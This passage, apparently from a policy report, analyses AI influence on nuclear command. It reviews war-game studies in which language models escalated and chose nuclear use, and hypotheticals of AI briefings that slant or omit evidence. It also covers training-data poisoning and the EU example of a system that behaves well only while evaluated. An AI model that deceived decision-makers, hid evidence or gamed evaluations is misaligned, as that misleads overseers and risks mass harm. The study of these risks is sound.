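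Both errors have contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 that killed three people, and attribute them partly to failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

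Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Chance determined whether the advice was right regardless of this label, so the label influenced trained people even though it gave them no information about the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues nonetheless interpret the change as well-calibrated trust, and testing is normally a good reason to trust a system.

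The experiment did not cover errors of omission, in which people miss something because the system raises no alert. A warning summary that left out a conflicting sensor reading would make this kind of error more likely.

### What "99 per cent accurate" means

A label can mislead even when it is true. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks, and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the occasions when there is no attack. The probability that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm, which statisticians call the base rate. If the base rate is *p*, Bayes' theorem gives:

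Probability of attack after an alarm = 0.99*p* ÷ (0.99*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*))

The table applies this formula to 100,000 occasions on which the system checks for an attack.

| Base rate | Real attacks | Attacks detected | False alarms | Probability that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1,000 | 990 | 990 | 50 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 100 | 99 | 999 | About 9 per cent |

In both rows, the system is right 99 per cent of the time. An AI could therefore write in a briefing that "a system with 99 per cent accuracy has detected an attack" without making a false statement. A president who took this to mean a 99 per cent chance of attack would overestimate the risk about twofold in the first row and elevenfold in the second. Under Tarsney's test of misleading effects, the briefing would be deceptive, but a ban on false statements would not cover it.

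AI could also influence the president's estimate of the base rate. Suppose that slanted intelligence summaries, read over several days, convinced a president that the chance of an attack had risen from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The president might barely notice the change. But when the alarm came, a correct calculation from the wrong base rate would give a 50 per cent chance of a real attack instead of 9 per cent, even though nobody had tampered with the warning system.

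A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. With a base rate of 0.1 per cent, if an equally accurate radar confirmed the satellite's alarm, the probability of an attack would rise from 9 to about 91 per cent. If the radar detected nothing, the probability would fall back to 0.1 per cent. Software that left the radar's reading out of a summary would therefore hide decisive evidence. But if the same AI system processed the data from both sensors, one fault could trigger both alarms, and the second would add little evidence.

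### What language models recommend in a crisis

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a model's recommendations might reach a commander. US European Command could give a model data on recent Russian troop movements and ask it how to deter an attack. Whether this would be dangerous depends partly on what the model tends to suggest.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which language models ran eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation during the simulation, even when the scenario began without a conflict. Nuclear attacks made up between 0 and 0.21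 per cent of actions by the four models with safety training, and about 7 per cent of actions by an unreleased version of GPT-4 without that training. The researchers present their work as a proof of concept, and they did not have people play the same game.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts. The experts, in 48 teams, played advisers to the US president in a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan. Three models then simulated teams in the same game, which offered 21 actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

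Some of the differences pointed away from escalation. All three models were more inclined than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but two of them were also more willing to use a new AI weapon to select targets. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the researchers told it the president's priorities in the game, even though these included avoiding an escalating crisis. The simulated discussions were a poor substitute for a real staff meeting, because the imaginary advisers rarely disagreed and describing them as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The experts never saw the models' choices, so the study does not measure whether AI would have changed their minds.

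In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model announced its next action and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident. The table shows the share of its games in which each model reached each of three levels of escalation. Tactical weapons are meant for use on or near a battlefield, while strategic weapons threaten an enemy's homeland.

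| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 per cent | 64 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 per cent | 29 per cent | 7 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 per cent | 36 per cent | 14 per cent |

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule escalated choices that were already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

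Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 more aggressive. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. This is worrying for nuclear command, where time is short, because a model could pass a safety test that has no deadline and still behave aggressively in an emergency. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline. The models were also playing leaders in a contest that one side would win, rather than advising a leader.

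*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in a role closer to an adviser's, asking them to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. The researchers put every version of each question to each model five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

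Part of the gap between these results and Payne's arises because Payne counted games with many turns, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, independently of the others, it would use them at least once in about 26 per cent of 15-turn games. This is still far below the rates Payne found, so the competitive setting and the wider range of nuclear options probably mattered too.

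The models in the benchmark often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some answers and a non-nuclear course in others. A commander who asked once would see a single confident recommendation, with no sign that asking again might have produced a different one.

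The wording of the question also affected the advice. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for one model and by about 4 points for two others, but did not significantly change them for the remaining five. Models also chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when advising the United States. A staff officer could therefore steer the advice just by how they word the question, perhaps without realising it.

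These experiments show that models sometimes recommend escalation, at rates that vary widely with the model and the situation. They do not show that models are generally more escalatory than human advisers. Only one of the four, by Lamparth and colleagues, made that comparison, and it used older models in a game without nuclear options. Recommending escalation is also not always a mistake, since deterrence relies on threats. Jensen and colleagues did not grade answers as right or wrong or test whether such advice changes human decisions, which they left to future research.

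### Whether nuclear commanders would respond in the same way

For several reasons, AI may have less influence on nuclear commanders than on the participants in these experiments. Commanders have more training than cadets, who were already less likely than the public to follow bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn also cite research suggesting that people become more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rise. Participants usually faced the AI alone, whereas a president has staff who can object, as well as other sources of information, such as a second sensor or an ally's intelligence service. These help less if they all rely on the same model.

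A leader might also refuse to listen to an AI. Participants in the 2025 persuasion experiments were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have such long political discussions with AI in ordinary life. A foreign chatbot is therefore less likely to win over a president. This is less reassuring about official briefings, which a president can hardly ignore during an attack.

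Other features of nuclear command could strengthen the influence. Time pressure tends to increase automation bias, according to the research that Horowitz and Kahn review. Commanders also have less opportunity to check a machine's output. The cadets' low error rate comes from rounds in which they could compare the aircraft with a guide, but a president cannot see the missile and has to rely on reports.

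Trust in official systems could add to the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Crews would get little practice in doubting a warning system that had worked well for years. Military procedures might even require them to trust it more than its accuracy justified. Training officers to be sceptical would then not help much, because they would be following orders.

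Even a small influence could change a leader's decision if the leader was already close to the threshold for acting. Suppose a president would retaliate only if they were at least 60 per cent sure that an attack was real. Advice that raised their estimate by nine percentage points would change the decision if they started at 55 per cent, but not if they started at 20. An experiment's average effect cannot show how often a real leader would be that close to the threshold.

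Armed forces could gather more direct evidence in their own exercises. For instance, they could randomly give some warning crews an AI summary with a planted error and others the original sensor data, then compare how confident each group was that an attack was under way. The crews would not feel the fear of a real attack, but the results would come from the people a restriction is meant to protect, using the procedures it would have to fit.

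## Existing pledges and laws on human control of nuclear weapons

Several nuclear-armed states have promised since 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. In UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a majority of the world's states demanded human control from all nuclear-armed states, and the US Congress has written a version of the principle into law. None of these texts was written to regulate influence on the decision-maker, but some could still restrict it, depending on what they require humans to control. A promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons covers the final choice, while one about the actions that inform that decision, or the systems behind it, might also cover how the decision-maker is briefed.

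### The US–China statement

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This commits both states to having a person make that decision. They could still let software detect an attack, assess the threat, write the briefing and recommend a response without breaking the promise, as long as a person then gave the order.

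The statement also leaves out decisions short of nuclear use. Dispersing bombers or moving missiles out of their garrisons can look to an adversary like preparation for an attack, but neither is a decision to use a nuclear weapon. An AI system that persuaded commanders to take such steps could bring a crisis closer to war without either government breaking its pledge.

This narrowness probably helped the two rivals agree, since neither had to describe its systems, define AI or accept inspections. The promise has some value because it rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but it does not cover the uses of AI that most interest the military, such as early warning and decision support. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an analysis from the Observer Research Foundation in India, adds that Russian sources see a use for AI in planning retaliation, while some Chinese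 experts warn against trusting it too much.

### The promise about "informing" decisions

In 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged to keep "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. They made the pledge in a joint paper for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American version, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, covers presidential decisions to start and to stop using nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly took note of the joint pledge in 2025 but attributed it only to France and the United Kingdom.

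Because this promise covers "informing" decisions, the government would break it if software turned satellite data into a threat rating and displayed it to the president with no officer in between. That system would still satisfy the US–China statement. Such automation is a realistic prospect. The Arms Control Association speech quotes a 2021 prediction about both nuclear and conventional operations by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body. At the time, data generally passed from a sensor through a series of people to a weapon, and the commission expected AI to automate some of the stages in between.

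The formula still leaves governments a lot of discretion. It does not define which actions are "critical", so each state decides whether, say, a weekly intelligence summary counts. It also does not specify what the person involved has to do, so an officer can meet the requirement either by studying the original sensor data or by glancing at a summary and forwarding it.

The United States tried to get more states to adopt the wording on human control. It included this wording in a February 2023 declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but left it out of the version that other states endorsed that November.

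A public promise by a single state can become legally binding if the state intends it to. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the court looked for a clear intention to be bound, which would be hard to find in the 2022 formula. The three governments presented it as their long-standing policy, and governments can normally change their policies.

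### What resolution 80/23 demands

Mexico began consultations on a resolution about AI in nuclear command in July 2025, and the General Assembly adopted it on 1 December. Like other UN resolutions, it has a preamble, which gives the Assembly's reasons, and operative paragraphs, which contain its requests. There are four of these:

1. The Assembly demands that, until states eliminate nuclear weapons, humans keep "control and oversight" over NC3 systems, including those that use AI.
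2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this and put it into practice. The policies should also state that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. States are to report on them voluntarily, as far as national security allows.
3. It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states would develop in existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings.
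4. It places the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026.

The first paragraph goes further than the US–China statement because it covers whole systems rather than one decision. Software that writes warning summaries is part of NC3, so humans would have to oversee it even if it made no decisions. The paragraph does not cover a commercial chatbot on an aide's laptop or a foreign intelligence service's fake personas.

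The second paragraph is harder to interpret. An AI system that recommends a strike does not obviously "initiate" a decision. But if a high threat rating from the software automatically triggered the call to the president, a strict reader might say that the software had initiated a decision by starting the process that leads to one. It is also unclear which states have to publish a policy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five of the nine nuclear-armed states as "nuclear-weapon states", so the other four could argue that the request does not apply to them.

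The preamble comes closer to addressing influence. The Assembly expresses concern that AI-driven decision-making could reduce human control, leave less time to respond and increase the possibility of "induced distortions in decision-making environments". A decision-making environment plausibly includes the reports, advice and options in front of a leader. A ranking with an undisclosed criterion or a summary that left out a sensor's data would distort it. But the resolution does not define the phrase, and it links these distortions to decision-making in NC3, so the phrase probably does not cover a forged video that reaches a president through the news.

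The next paragraph of the preamble expresses concern about "flawed, inaccurate or misleading outputs and understandings". The word "understandings" extends the concern from what a machine produces to what people come to believe. The same paragraph, however, describes cognitive and automation biases as affecting "training data and algorithmic design". Automation bias arises mainly in the person who accepts the output, so officers could still trust the result too much even if a government improved its data and algorithms.

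Both concerns appear only as reasons. The remedy in the operative paragraphs is human control and oversight. This would help against a machine acting without people, but less clearly when the machine has distorted people's judgement.

No part of the resolution is legally binding, even where it uses the verb "demands", because under the UN Charter the Assembly can only make recommendations to states on such matters.

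### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The additional vote against came from the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

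The committee also voted separately on the paragraph about misleading outputs. The table combines the votes in the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) with the reasons each state gave. Each of the nine states cast the same vote on the whole text in the committee as in the full Assembly.

| State | Paragraph on misleading outputs | Whole resolution | Stated reason |
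|---|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Against | Against | The text did not reflect AI's possible benefits for NC3 |
| Russia | Against | Against | The initiative was premature, and states had not agreed what AI or human control means |
| Israel | Against | Against | None known |
| North Korea | Abstained | Against | None known |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear-weapon states' reasons |
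| India | Abstained | Abstained | Key concepts lacked a common meaning, and AI could improve NC3 |
| Pakistan | In favour | Abstained | The text left out risks beyond NC3 and differences between states' practices |

Russia's and India's reasons come from their own statements in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) and *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) summarises the reasons of the other five states that gave any.

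Russia argued that nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter mainly among themselves, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. It also predicted that promises made without agreed definitions would be open to many interpretations. The second objection is sound, because definitions already differ. Mennesson and Harjani count only systems trained on large datasets as AI in this context, while the Federation of American Scientists' workshop does not limit the term in this way. Under the narrower definition, a state could leave older warning software out of the policy that the resolution asks it to publish.

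The complaint that the resolution neglects AI's benefits also has some basis in the text. The preamble mentions opportunities, but only for nuclear disarmament, such as verifying that states have given up their weapons. It does not mention that AI might prevent a false alarm by recognising a faulty sensor. Some states without nuclear weapons shared this concern. Japan abstained because it wanted more balance between risks and opportunities. Australia wanted the same but voted in favour, describing the resolution as a signal of demand for human control.

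The American objection probably extends beyond the nuclear resolution. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. The United States voted against it after supporting a similar text in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American warning about "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. Bjertén and Varella (2025) report in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* that American diplomats also called attempts to decide AI's future at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty". France and Britain neither opposed the broader resolution nor abstained on it. A sentence about AI's benefits for early warning might therefore win over France and Britain more easily than the United States.

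Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear-weapon states had another motive, which was to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. This would explain why France and Britain voted against a text that approvingly cites their own promise, although their stated reason could explain it too.

Concessions during the negotiations did not change the result. Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it.

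The paragraph on misleading outputs won 94 votes, compared with 115 for the whole resolution. Lower turnout explains part of the difference, since 149 states took part in the vote on the paragraph and 167 in the vote on the resolution. Among states taking part, 63 per cent supported the paragraph and 69 per cent supported the resolution. Switzerland supported the resolution but abstained on the paragraph because it seemed to confuse general digital risks, such as intrusion, with risks specific to AI. Switzerland also thought the wording might overstate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents.

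Pakistan was the only nuclear-armed state to support the preamble paragraph on misleading outputs, and it criticised the resolution for leaving out risks beyond NC3. A rule on AI influence would have to deal with some of those risks, but Pakistan's support for one preamble paragraph does not mean it would accept such a rule. Nobody requested a separate vote on the paragraph about "induced distortions", so the record does not show which states objected to that idea.

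### The declaration of December 2026

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 2021, bans the weapons for states that join it. On 4 December 2026, at the treaty's first review conference, its 75 parties called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure that their weapons are under human control. They also warned about building AI and other new technologies into nuclear command systems.

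All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report. The parties to the treaty have no nuclear weapons, so their call for human control is a request to states outside it. Twenty-six states that had signed but not ratified the treaty also attended, as did 46 observers. This suggests wide interest in nuclear dangers, but attending as an observer does not show agreement with the declaration.

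### American law

US rules on human control also differ in what they cover. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024, is a policy statement that the use of AI should not compromise three nuclear safeguards: the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions".

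These safeguards mainly protect the steps that follow the president's decision. Under section 1638, AI should not forge a launch order or remove the crew members who turn the keys. But the section does not mention the warning, the briefing or the choice of options. If a president ordered a strike because of a misleading AI summary, people would still be expected under the section to carry out the order faithfully.

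Defence authorisation acts are annual, but a statement of policy in one normally stands beyond the fiscal year, until Congress amends or repeals it. The section sets no penalty for violations.

The Biden administration issued a broader rule in its October 2024 framework for the use of AI in national security. It forbids government agencies to use AI in ways that remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This made the 2022 formula, which had described policy, an instruction to officials.

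This instruction covers the briefing, but as an executive directive it has weaker legal authority than section 1638, and it became less secure when Donald Trump took office in January 2025. It also applies to agencies that remove a human from the loop, so it would not cover a president who privately asked a chatbot whether an attack was real.

In 2023, Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence bill, which would have prohibited federal spending on the use of an autonomous weapons system to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for one, without meaningful human control. Such a ban has more force than a policy statement because officials cannot lawfully spend money for a purpose Congress has forbidden. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

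The bill would have covered the selection of targets, which planners do long before a crisis, so it would have applied at an earlier stage than section 1638. It would still have left most AI influence unrestricted, because it dealt with autonomous weapons and not with decision-support systems, such as software that ranks targets and lets a planner choose among them.

### A human decision based on a slanted briefing

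Suppose that warning software writes a summary that reports high confidence in an attack but omits a radar that has detected nothing. An officer reads the summary and passes it on, the STRATCOM commander recommends retaliation, and the president gives the order. People made every decision, so the government kept its promise in the US–China statement. But human control did not serve its purpose, because the president would probably have waited if the summary had mentioned the radar.

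The case illustrates a general gap in these promises. People value human control partly because a person might notice a machine's mistake and refuse to act on it. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false, partly because a real attack would have involved many more of them. A person can catch such a mistake only with some knowledge that does not come from the machine. If software supplies the facts, the options and the recommendation, the president can still reject the recommendation but may have no reason to.

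Automation bias could widen this gap even if humans kept the final choice. In a speech for the Arms Control Association, Kimball also raises the concern that faster operations could weaken human oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it. If planners had no time to question the options software produced, the president would still choose freely, but from a list that nobody had properly examined.

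One reply is that a deceived person is not really in control. A driver whose speedometer reads too low controls the steering wheel and pedals but does not fully control the car's speed. If human control over a nuclear decision means informed control, the existing pledges already rule out a slanted briefing.

This account of control is hard to find in the promises, although it is a reasonable view of what control ought to mean. Leaders always act on partly mistaken information, much of it from people. If any serious error removed human control, a president misled by an ordinary spy would also have broken the promise, and governments probably did not mean that. When governments explain their promises, they talk about who makes the decision. India told the First Committee that decisions to use nuclear weapons "would be taken by humans". Supporters of resolution 80/23 spoke in similar terms.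 Iran wanted states never to delegate nuclear decisions to autonomous systems, and Zimbabwe wanted AI never to be in a position to make launch decisions.

### Whether "informing" or "oversight" closes the gap

A better reply relies on the broader texts. The 2022 formula covers actions that inform a decision, and resolution 80/23 requires oversight of the systems that produce the information. For each of these texts and the US–China statement, the table shows which of the six hypothetical cases used earlier to compare definitions of manipulation would be inconsistent with it. The results are inferences from the wording, since no government has ruled on such cases.

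| Case | US–China statement | 2022 formula on "informing" | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: military software ranks strike options | No | If nobody reviews a critical ranking | If nobody oversees the software |
| B: a warning summary omits a dissenting sensor | No | If nobody reviews the summary | Perhaps, if nobody tested for omissions |
| C: foreign AI personas cultivate a leader's aides | No | No | No |
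| D: a leader consults a commercial chatbot | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| E: a rival openly sends AI-written deterrent messages | No | No | No |
| F: an AI system slants its briefings | No | If nobody reviews the briefings | Perhaps, if proper oversight would have revealed the slant |

The word "informing" brings cases A, B and F within reach, but in those cases it mostly requires a human presence. For example, two officers might each review 1,000 warning summaries, with software omitting a conflicting sensor reading from ten of each officer's summaries. The first officer compares every summary with the original readings and catches nine of the ten omissions. The second reads only the summaries, which don't show that a reading is missing, and catches none. Both officers are involved in informing the decision, even though the second lets all ten misleading summaries through.

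The formula promises "control" as well as involvement, and can fairly be read as requiring more than the second officer's role, because that officer does not control what the summary contains. But it gives no standard for how much the officer must know or check, so a government that employed only the second officer could claim to be keeping its promise.

"Oversight" offers the stronger case. In ordinary usage, people who oversee a system test it, monitor its errors and can correct it or switch it off. A government that had never checked its briefing software for omissions could hardly claim to oversee it. States could agree on this meaning through the common understandings the resolution calls for, which would cover much of cases B and F without a new treaty. But Switzerland found that the text did not deal with the specifics of human control in the nuclear field or set out concretely enough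 how states should follow it up, which suggests that much work remains.

Even careful oversight could miss a bias in an AI system. Mennesson and Harjani note that little data exists to train or test AI for nuclear command, so a system that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. An adversary could also tamper with the training data so that the software ignored a particular kind of threat, and the fault might stay hidden until that threat appeared. Because governments keep their NC3 systems secret, outsiders would have trouble judging whether oversight was serious or only a formality.

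Neither word does much to address cases C and D, because existing promises of human control concern how a state runs its own nuclear forces. A government could keep all of these promises while a rival's personas befriended its leader's aides, or while the leader asked a commercial chatbot whether to retaliate.

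## What laws against manipulation forbid, and whom they protect

Outside nuclear command, legislators and courts have dealt with improper influence in two ways. Some laws forbid a technique, such as subliminal messages, whoever the target is. Others protect people in a particular role, such as jurors, from influence that would be lawful if directed at anyone else. A rule for nuclear command could borrow from both, but the main AI law that forbids techniques excludes military uses, and the laws that protect roles mostly restrain people, not software.

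### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It forbids anyone to market, supply or use an AI system in the EU if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses a subliminal technique, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one.
2. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour.
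3. It does this by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how authorities should read each element of the ban. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They favour a narrow reading because the fines are so high.

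Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness. The guidelines list images that flash by too quickly to notice, as well as misdirection, which draws attention to some content so that the person misses the rest. A warning display that enlarged a satellite alarm and shrank a contradictory radar reading might count as misdirection.

The Commission holds that the ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, although the word "purposefully" seems to require a human manipulator. A system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because using them led to better ratings from human testers. Incidental manipulation is exempt if the provider took suitable precautions. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, which puts the Act closer to Noggle's view of manipulation than to that of Susser and colleagues. According to the guidelines,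 manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or "situational factors". A seven-minute deadline is plausibly a situational factor.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people. The Commission gives the example of a system that recognises when it is being evaluated, behaves well until the evaluation ends, and then resumes its earlier conduct. According to the Commission, a chatbot's ordinary factual errors may fall outside the ban if the provider warned users and built in safeguards, and if the system is neither meant for nor used in sensitive settings such as health or elections, where errors are likely to have serious consequences. If the Act applied to nuclear warning, a supplier would struggle to argue that it was a less sensitive setting than health or elections.

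Authorities normally judge whether a technique distorts behaviour by its likely effect on an average member of the targeted group. They do not have to show that it changed a decision, but even a likely effect would be difficult to prove in nuclear command. When the manipulation is tailored to one person, they can consider the effect on that person instead. This would matter for a rule about heads of government, because evidence about average people may be a poor guide to how a particular president would react. The guidelines also cite a ruling under consumer law that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. On that reasoning, a briefing that truthfully called a warning system "99 per cent accurate" could be deceptive if most of its alarms were false.

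Nuclear war would be a significant harm. The Commission counts death and injury, including to third parties, and gives weight to scale and irreversibility. It is harder to show that the harm is "reasonably likely". If slanted briefings raised the annual chance of a mistaken launch from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, and such a launch would kill 50 million people, the expected toll would rise by 50,000 deaths a year, but the harm would still be very unlikely in any given year. The Commission connects the phrase to whether the provider could have foreseen the harm and whether a plausible causal link exists. That leaves some room to count a small risk of an enormous disaster, though a court that read the ban narrowly might not count it.

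The harm requirement also makes the ban one-sided, which nuclear states would be unlikely to accept. If a foreign service deceived a leader into holding fire during a false alarm, the deception would probably prevent harm, so Article 5(1)(a) would permit it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but left this ban unchanged. It added prohibitions on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, which apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The way these prohibitions divide responsibility might suit briefing software. A provider is liable if the forbidden output is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards.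 A user is liable only for using the system for the forbidden purpose. Under a similar rule for nuclear command, a developer would be liable for a slanted summary if testing could have revealed the slant, but an officer who unknowingly passed the summary on would not.

### What the military exclusion leaves covered

Article 2(3) exempts AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as people market, supply or use them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so a private contractor running early-warning software for the French armed forces would be as exempt as the forces themselves. Every AI system inside the official NC3 chain is therefore outside the EU's ban on manipulation.

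Recital 24, in the Act's preamble, gives two reasons for the exclusion: national security remains the sole responsibility of the member states, and public international law is a more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The second reason would be more convincing if the international texts on AI in nuclear command were binding and addressed manipulation.

The exclusion is less complete when an official uses a civilian product. Suppose a French president asked a commercial chatbot whether a reported missile was real. According to the recital, the Act does not cover the use of a civilian system for national security purposes, so the president would have no duties under it. But the company would already have put the chatbot on the European market for civilian purposes. The words "in so far" suggest that the exclusion covers the president's use but leaves the company's duties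 in place. The recital also explicitly requires providers of systems marketed for both civilian and military purposes to comply.

The result would be much the same if the president's question counted as a private matter. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties of users, but it does not exempt the provider. The European Commission expects chatbot providers to take proportionate measures, such as safe design and restrictions on use, to prevent manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm. A head of state would therefore benefit from a rule meant for everyone, but only a little, because a company could test its chatbot thoroughly for financial scams and encouragement of self-harm without knowing how it would respond to a leader in a nuclear crisis.

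Geography limits this protection further, because France is the only nuclear-armed state in the EU. The Act applies to foreign companies if they offer their systems in the EU or if people there use the output, but it does not cover an American president's use of an American chatbot in Washington. The president would benefit only if the company chose to use the same safeguards worldwide.

A foreign intelligence service might also claim the exclusion, since Article 2(3) does not specify whose national security it means. A court could reject the claim because the recital bases the exclusion on the responsibilities of EU member states, which a hostile service does not have.

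*The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that the exclusion contravenes earlier EU case law and that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. The Court of Justice has held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. A future ruling might bring some police and border systems back under the Act, but probably not nuclear command, which is clearly a matter of defence.

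### Consumer law and rules on disclosing bots

EU consumer law has a lower threshold than the AI Act and does not require significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids businesses from misleading or pressuring consumers in ways likely to make an average consumer take a commercial decision they would not otherwise have taken. The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. The directive also treats leaving out material information as misleading, whether or not the business meant to mislead. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission similarly counts an omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision.

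This is a better template than the AI Act for software that omits a conflicting sensor reading by mistake, because the test is what the reader needed to know. But consumer law itself could not apply to such software. The directive protects people acting outside their profession when they deal with a business, and a warning officer is at work. A president who paid for a chatbot at home would be a consumer when choosing the subscription, but not when ordering a nuclear strike, because that is not a commercial decision.

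The Commission proposed on 11 November 2026 to replace the directive. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would turn the directive's substance into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and would add nearly twenty obligations on digital services. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions. The proposal would ban "dark patterns", design tricks that push people into decisions. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) gives the example of a false claim that a product has almost sold out. Software that understated the time a president had left to respond would use the same trick, but the new law would still cover only dealings between businesses and consumers.

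Disclosure rules require less. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. The law firm Pearl Cohen notes an exception when this is obvious from the circumstances. Users of AI also have to label deepfakes. *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (European Commission, 2026) lists reducing deception and manipulation as one aim of these duties. California's bot law, enacted in 2018, is narrower. It forbids using a bot to deceive someone in California about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, so it would not cover a bot that deceived a general about a missile launch.

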